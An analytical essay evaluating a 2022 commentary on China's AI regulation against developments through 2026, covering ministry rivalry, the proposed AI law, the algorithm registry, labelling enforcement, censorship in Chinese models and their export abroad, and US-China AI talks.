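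The order in which ministries sign rules matters in China because it affects their budgets and their officials' careers, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie's history describes the NDRC as a central coordinator of AI policy that challenged the CAC's dominance, partly by assessing how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence. The CAC kept control of content. The NDRC was again the second signatory on the companion rules and the ethics rules of 2026. It also promotes "AI Plus", a campaign to spread AI through the economy, and plans to expand it between 2026 and 2030, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

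The commentary describes three approaches, all of them ways to control AI or make it trustworthy. It leaves out any agency whose main interest is growth, though from 2023 that interest helped determine how strict the rules would be.

The NDRC has also become a leading voice on a comprehensive AI law, which Sheehan did not discuss in 2022. In July 2023 he wrote that there were no firm deadlines, but a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. On that timetable, China would have had a law by mid-2026 at the latest. He drew on the precedent of internet regulation, where years of narrow rules had led to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017.

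The government postponed the plan and amended the Cybersecurity Law instead. The legislature passed the amendment in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but doesn't set detailed duties for companies. SESEC interprets it as a call for more practical ways to ensure the ethical use of AI, which the ethics rules then provided.

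In 2026 officials returned to the idea of a separate AI law. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation. On 31 July an NDRC spokesman said the agency would speed up work on the law while balancing development and safety, according to TMTPost's *NDRC Will Speed Up the Legislative Process for the AI Law* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director at the NDRC, promised to accelerate "basic, comprehensive" legislation, along with narrower laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026), which reported this, noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

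The statement is weak evidence that a law is close. The cabinet had announced preparations for one more than three years earlier, and Wang's reported remarks included no date for a draft. The remarks do suggest that the NDRC will have a say in what the law contains.

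## Effects in China and abroad by 2026

The contest between ministries decided who writes China's AI rules. Claims 6, 7 and 8, and much of claim 1, depend on whether those rules changed anything for users, companies or foreign governments.

### Switches and explanations

The clearest change for users is that they can turn off algorithmic recommendations, an option the Carnegie Endowment credits the early rules with pushing platforms to offer. Without figures on how many people do so, nobody can say whether this changed what most users see. Carnegie also judges that many provisions were too vague to enforce, citing the duty to transmit "positive energy", which is a propaganda clause rather than a consumer protection.

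The rules did much less to tell the public how algorithms work. Sheehan and Du called the first registry entries "almost completely devoid of meaningful detail". The registry has since grown quickly, reaching 5,822 algorithms, nearly 88% of them for generative AI, from 3,787 organisations by November 2025 (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*). The CAC still publishes only a short summary of each algorithm. It releases the summaries in batches of Word documents, so searching the whole registry requires downloading and combining them first.

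Pi and colleagues compare this with Britain's register of algorithms used in government. The British register had only about eighty records by 2025, but the public can search them and read how each tool works and what effects it may have. A British department can still use a tool it has failed to register, whereas a Chinese company that fails to register may have to take its service down.

Chinese officials see the full filings, but at first they understood the technology only crudely. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff resorted to "metaphors and simplified language" to explain things to the CAC. Sheehan (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that years of meetings with companies had since given the regulators a much better understanding. Pi and colleagues still doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed filings.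 Both may be right, since checking thousands of self-assessments is a much bigger job than understanding how a video feed works.

The best evidence that a user can get an explanation from a platform comes from a Beijing Internet Court case, described in *User Sues Platform after It Judges Original Content "Unlabelled AI"* (2026), a Chinese radio report on the Beijing Daily's website. A user posted a short written answer. The platform decided that the answer contained unlabelled AI-generated text, hid it and barred the user from posting for a day. The user appealed to the platform without success, then sued. The platform told the court that software had flagged the text and a person had confirmed the finding, but said it did not have to explain the method because it involved technical secrets.

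The court ruled for the user. A quick online reply leaves no drafts behind, so the user could hardly prove authorship. The platform controlled the detection tool and therefore had to provide reasonable evidence or an explanation. It provided neither, so the court found it in breach of contract and ordered it to restore the post and delete the record of the violation. One of the judges, Gao Ya, said that platforms should explain such tools in terms users can understand, and can't refuse to do so merely by citing trade secrets.

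That is a real remedy, but as reported it rests on the user's contract with the platform rather than on the 2022 rules, which require platforms to explain their algorithms. It also gives companies little reason to study the inner workings of their models, because a platform could probably satisfy the court by describing in plain words how its detector works and how users can challenge a mistake.

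Claim 6 was that duties to explain, if put into practice, could lead companies to experiment with disclosure and interpretability. The registry produced new disclosure, though mostly to the state. No company is known to have taken up interpretability research because of the rules. Sheehan and Du had wondered in 2022 when, "if ever", such research would be good enough for regulators to use.

### Penalties for missing labels

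Officials have enforced the labelling rules much more visibly. In November 2025, less than three months after the rules took effect, the CAC announced warnings, orders to correct and app-store removals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. Regulators then targeted people who post content. In February 2026, TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* reported that regulators had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, including invented stories and impersonations of public figures.

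In April 2026 the CAC named three ByteDance products for AI labeling failures: the video editor CapCut, the virtual-character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina. Local officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties on responsible personnel", according to *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026). Reuters noted the regulator gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone paid a fine.

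*Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) reports that officials ordered a smaller company in Sichuan to take down its mini-program, an app inside WeChat. The app offered AI chat and image generation without visible labels, hidden labels or labels on exported files. HexCode concludes that poor labelling can lead directly to removal, but the company had also skipped a required security assessment, so the case doesn't show that missing labels alone would have led to removal. A company in Jiangsu that resold access to several large models, also without an assessment, received a warning and an order to correct the problem.

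None of these cases punished a company for failing to explain an algorithm.

To mark the first anniversary of the labelling rules, Beijing's regulator reported that 68 major companies in the city were using both visible and hidden labels, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026). The regulator also reported that companies had labelled 597 billion items when they were generated and more than 800 million during distribution. These figures don't show how much AI-made material still circulates without a label.

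In April 2026, the CAC also began a broader campaign against AI misuse. In the first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products and took down nine open-source datasets, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *China's Internet Regulator Tackles AI Misuse* (2026). For the second phase, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that officials removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The targets were false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Officials are clearly using the rules, but the totals mix consumer protection with ordinary censorship, and nobody outside the CAC can separate the two.

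### Did regulation hold Chinese companies back?

In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI, saying that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a slimmer version on 2 June. Sheehan's article, published the next day, used China's own record to answer this worry:

1. For four years, China had the most extensive and burdensome AI regulations in the world.
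2. Over the same four years, China largely caught up with the United States in AI.
3. Regulation and competitiveness are therefore compatible.

Sheehan supports the first premise with the tests and data checks that Chinese companies must complete before release. Trump's order, by comparison, sets up a voluntary programme in which the government tests powerful models thirty days before release. The Chinese requirements hurt companies at first. Some waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

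Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that China was strategically lenient, and that its rules offered the public little protection while signalling support for the industry.

Some local practice fits that view, since free coaching and subsidies make the rules less of a burden than they look on paper. Beijing's internet regulator has set up four service stations that coach companies through the filing for free and check their papers in advance. One of its officials said this had greatly shortened the process and cut its cost, according to Qianlong's *259 Models Filed, over 1.4 Billion Daily Calls* (2026). The regulator plans to let the stations register some products themselves and to appraise each station annually, based partly on the number of registrations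 and product quality, which would give the stations a reason to approve filings. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000) for each registered algorithm.

Sheehan himself qualifies the second premise. He writes that American companies regained some of their advantage over the past year because they have far more capital and computing power.

Sheehan says regulation "didn't cause" China to catch up, and he gives much of the credit to the country's researchers and the engineering resources of its large technology companies. He thinks the style of regulation helped too, because narrow rules that officials revised often were easier to work under than one comprehensive law would have been.

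The conclusion is modest enough to hold despite most of this. One country that regulated AI and still caught up refutes the idea that regulation always means falling behind. It can't show that regulation did no harm, because nobody knows what the companies that abandoned generative AI would have built. China's generative AI rules also exempt research and models that a company hasn't released to the public, so they make it harder to launch a chatbot than to improve one. China's example therefore doesn't show what a law that restricted training would do.

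The early delays matter more for claim 1 than the later success, because rules that were only for show would not have kept products off the market for months or driven companies into another line of business. If Zhang is right, the burden was lighter than Sheehan suggests, but still real.

### Control and protection

Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that China's rules change a great deal for the worse. People often confuse this human rights critique with the fig-leaf objection, which holds that the rules change nothing. Tests have found that leading Chinese models refuse questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, evade them or repeat the official line. Wang argues that this removes information and also shapes what a model presents as fact and what it treats as controversial.

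The critique is even stronger because China's registry covers companies, while Britain's covers the government. Wang cites an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report that China uses language models for minority languages to deepen surveillance of ethnic minorities. A right to switch off video recommendations does not protect them from this surveillance.

Rules written largely for censorship can still restrain companies and protect some users. The user in the Beijing case got the post back, and companies must now treat children who use AI companions differently from adults. In AI Proem's 2026 podcast *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, Sheehan also described labour arbitrators ruling that a company can't fire someone just because AI can do the job. That protection comes from labour law, not the AI rules, but it suggests that the government is willing to restrain companies for reasons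 other than censorship. Sheehan links it to official anxiety about unemployment and social stability.

Both sides are describing the same system. Its protections are real, but they apply against companies, not the state. If Wang is right about the effects on Chinese models, that supports claim 1, because rules that determine what chatbots will say about Tiananmen plainly have practical effects. The critique is stronger as an objection to what the commentary left out. Sheehan asked in 2022 what others could learn from the rules, but not who would be worse off under them.

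### Influence on foreign law

Claim 7 was that China's experiment could inform European arguments over a right to explanation and, if it succeeded, shape regulation worldwide. No foreign law or court ruling is known to have drawn on the Chinese rules.

China adopted binding rules on deepfakes and chatbots early, but that doesn't show that other countries copied them, and in some areas other governments moved first. Britain launched its algorithm register in November 2021, months before China's filing duty took effect. California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025, before China's companion rules were final. In December 2020, the European Commission proposed its Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms disclose how their recommendation systems work and offer a version without profiling. The CAC released its first draft rules on recommendation algorithms eight months later.

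In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled on the right to an explanation of automated decisions, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract on the basis of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. If the company objected that this would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the interests on each side. The Beijing Internet Court also declined to treat trade secrecy as decisive, but the European court reached a similar answer separately, under the EU's 2016 data protection law.

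Sheehan said on the podcast that when he turned to Chinese regulation in 2021, he was betting that China's domestic choices would "really ripple out internationally". The clearest international effect so far may be his own June 2026 article, which uses China as evidence in an American argument, though that argument is about competitiveness, which is not the kind of effect meant in claim 7.

The Chinese government promotes a model of AI governance abroad through its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and its action plan of 2025. Both stress national sovereignty and development and have little to do with registries or explanations. Wang points out that the 2025 plan doesn't address freedom of expression or access to information. State control over AI could spread if other governments adopt these principles, even without copying Chinese law.

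### Content controls inside exported models

Chinese rules could also affect other countries through downloadable models, a route the commentary did not mention. A Chinese developer that wants to offer a chatbot at home trains its model to avoid forbidden answers. It then publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download. When a foreign company adapts the model to a local language or task, some of the original restrictions remain.

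Wang gives several examples, drawing partly on the China Media Project, a research group. In Uganda, a chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 model repeated Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Three European assessments found that the distortions in leading Chinese models extended beyond China's domestic sensitivities to topics such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Some companies outside China that deployed a DeepSeek model tried to remove its pro-Party bias, not always successfully, and others didn't try.

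China's rules require a model to handle questions about Tiananmen in a particular way, but they don't require it to be polite about Uganda's government. That politeness may be a side effect of training the model to be cautious about those in power, or it may have some other cause. Foreign developers can retrain an open model, but not one they can reach only through a company's website.

Still, this is the best evidence that China's rules affect people in other countries, and they do so without needing any foreign legislature's approval. The models spread because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Wang cites a Chinese newspaper's claim that they accounted for over half of global use in February 2026, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The figure should be treated with caution because nobody has a complete count of global use.

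### Talks between the United States and China

Claim 8 was that early knowledge of how Chinese institutions test AI could help in future negotiations over autonomous weapons. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. No public information suggests that knowledge of Chinese testing played a part in the talks or the agreement.

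Broader diplomacy on military AI has produced little that would require such knowledge. Wang records that China refused to endorse a blueprint for military AI that dozens of countries backed at a summit in Seoul in September 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in early 2026, China and the United States both did not join the joint declaration. No known negotiation between them has reached the point where one side would need to judge the other's tests of a weapon, so claim 8 remains untested.

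Sheehan's 2026 guide to which Chinese bodies American officials should talk to about AI comes closest to the use he had in mind. It covers the same agencies as the 2022 commentary, but it is advice for talks that might happen and doesn't show that knowing about these agencies has helped in any.
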